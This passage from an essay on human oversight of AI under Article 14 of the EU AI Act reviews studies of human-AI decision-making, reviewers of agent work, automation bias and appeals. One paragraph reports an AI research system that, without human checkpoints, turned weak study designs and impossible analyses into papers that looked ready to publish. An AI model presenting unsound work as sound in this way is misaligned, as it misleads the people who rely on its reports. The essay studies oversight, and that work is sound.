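The analysis is a limited test of the law. Most of the experiments took place in artificial settings, and few tested oversight in which a person watches a system and occasionally steps in. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages cannot predict what will happen in a particular office. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores favours whichever of the two was lucky, which may make combinations look slightly worse than they are.

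Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

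The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Leaving out the most unusual of them reduces the figure to −0.20. The agents may also have made undetected mistakes, since Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of their work. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies found effects in the same direction. The newer set includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models were probably weaker than those of late 2026. If AI's advantage over people on these tasks has since grown, the loss from giving people the final say may have grown too.

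### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites or changing a program, so a reviewer has more to check than a single answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies on how to present the agent's work. Participants using an existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries, missed small errors that had large effects. Other designs that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also make people feel justified in relying on the agent too much.

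The researchers then built a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster review saves money, but the extra confidence is a drawback if an organisation treats it as evidence that the work is correct.

Programmers face a similar problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in its work but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran general checks instead of tests designed to expose a particular fault. The paper also cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

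The amount of checking a system needs can also be hard to guess from its accuracy. In another study the paper cites, the accuracy of two systems working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's to reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its finished output alone, and that developers cannot test for every failure in advance. It concludes that people need to be more closely involved while the agent works. That may help, but the display experiments suggest that seeing more of the process is not enough.

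Some evidence also favours human checks. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested a system called HLER, in which AI does social science research but must pass checkpoints staffed by people. Without such constraints, the AI turned weak study designs and impossible analyses into papers that looked ready to publish. HLER caught many of these problems earlier, documented them more clearly or stopped the work at a checkpoint. The benefit was largest for a historical dataset with unusual conventions and little published research for the model to have learned from.

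HLER did not make the research fully reliable, and its other constraints may account for some of the improvement. But people helped most where the model was weakest, which agrees with the meta-analysis.

### Training, time, authority and design

A defender of Article 14 could point out that many of these reviewers were volunteers in short experiments, without the training or support that the Act requires organisations to give their overseers.

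Training can help with the loss of practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A benefits office could have its officials decide some claims without the software, though this takes staff time. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Green accepts that training reduces automation bias, but cites research showing that some bias remains.

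More time would let a reviewer work through a case instead of glancing at it, but the review may then take as much work as making the decision without software. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators even performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the software, since they cannot correct anything without it. But the American judges already had full authority, and used it in ways Green considers mostly harmful. Authority improves decisions only if the reviewer can tell which outputs are wrong.

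Design may be more promising. Green mentions experiments in which results improved when people had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the software's recommendation. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should make their failures obvious, and that a computer whose decisions people must check should use methods they can follow, even if other methods are more efficient.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people who received explanations gained more from the AI, but that gain is relative to people working alone and does not show that they did better than the AI alone.

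Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having a person approve all of it. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the studies also differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to draw a conclusion.

An organisation could test whether its own reviewers help by giving them cases with known answers. These would have to include several hundred correct decisions, as well as planted errors, to show whether reviewers wrongly reverse 3 per cent of the correct decisions or 1 per cent. Planting too many errors would backfire because, as Bainbridge warned, operators stop trusting a system that seems to fail often.

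For some decisions, nobody knows the right answer. A university, for example, cannot be sure which rejected applicants would have done well. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this uncertainty makes it hard to prove that a reviewer relied too much on the software, and concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove it.

### Being heard and answering for a decision

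There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can respond. Green acknowledges that people find decisions by algorithms less fair and that being judged by an algorithm can feel dehumanising. Fair procedure also requires that people know about a decision and can challenge it. Many of the laws in Green's survey therefore let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision.

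This kind of review differs from Article 14's oversight because the person affected starts it and can supply facts that the software never had. It can also be more accurate, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Suppose that of the 1,000 benefit claimants, 15 of the 20 who received wrong decisions appeal, as do 60 of those who received right ones. If an official corrects 60 per cent of the wrong decisions in these appeals and reverses 3 per cent of the right ones, that removes 9 errors and adds about 2. The number of wrong decisions would fall from 20 to 13, whereas having the same official review every claim would raise it to 37.

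The benefit depends on people appealing. If only 5 of the 20 appeal, the official removes 3 errors and adds 2. Green objects that many people do not know about this right or lack the means to use it, and that a wrong decision may do harm before anyone corrects it. Appeals also do not correct errors in the claimant's favour, because nobody has a reason to report them.

Accountability is another reason to involve a person, because a court or a claimant can question an official about a decision. But the official can answer only for what they had the power to change. Someone who approves hundreds of decisions a day did not choose the software, set its error rate or decide how long each review should take. The agency's leaders and the provider made those choices, and they should remain responsible for them even when an official signs the decision.
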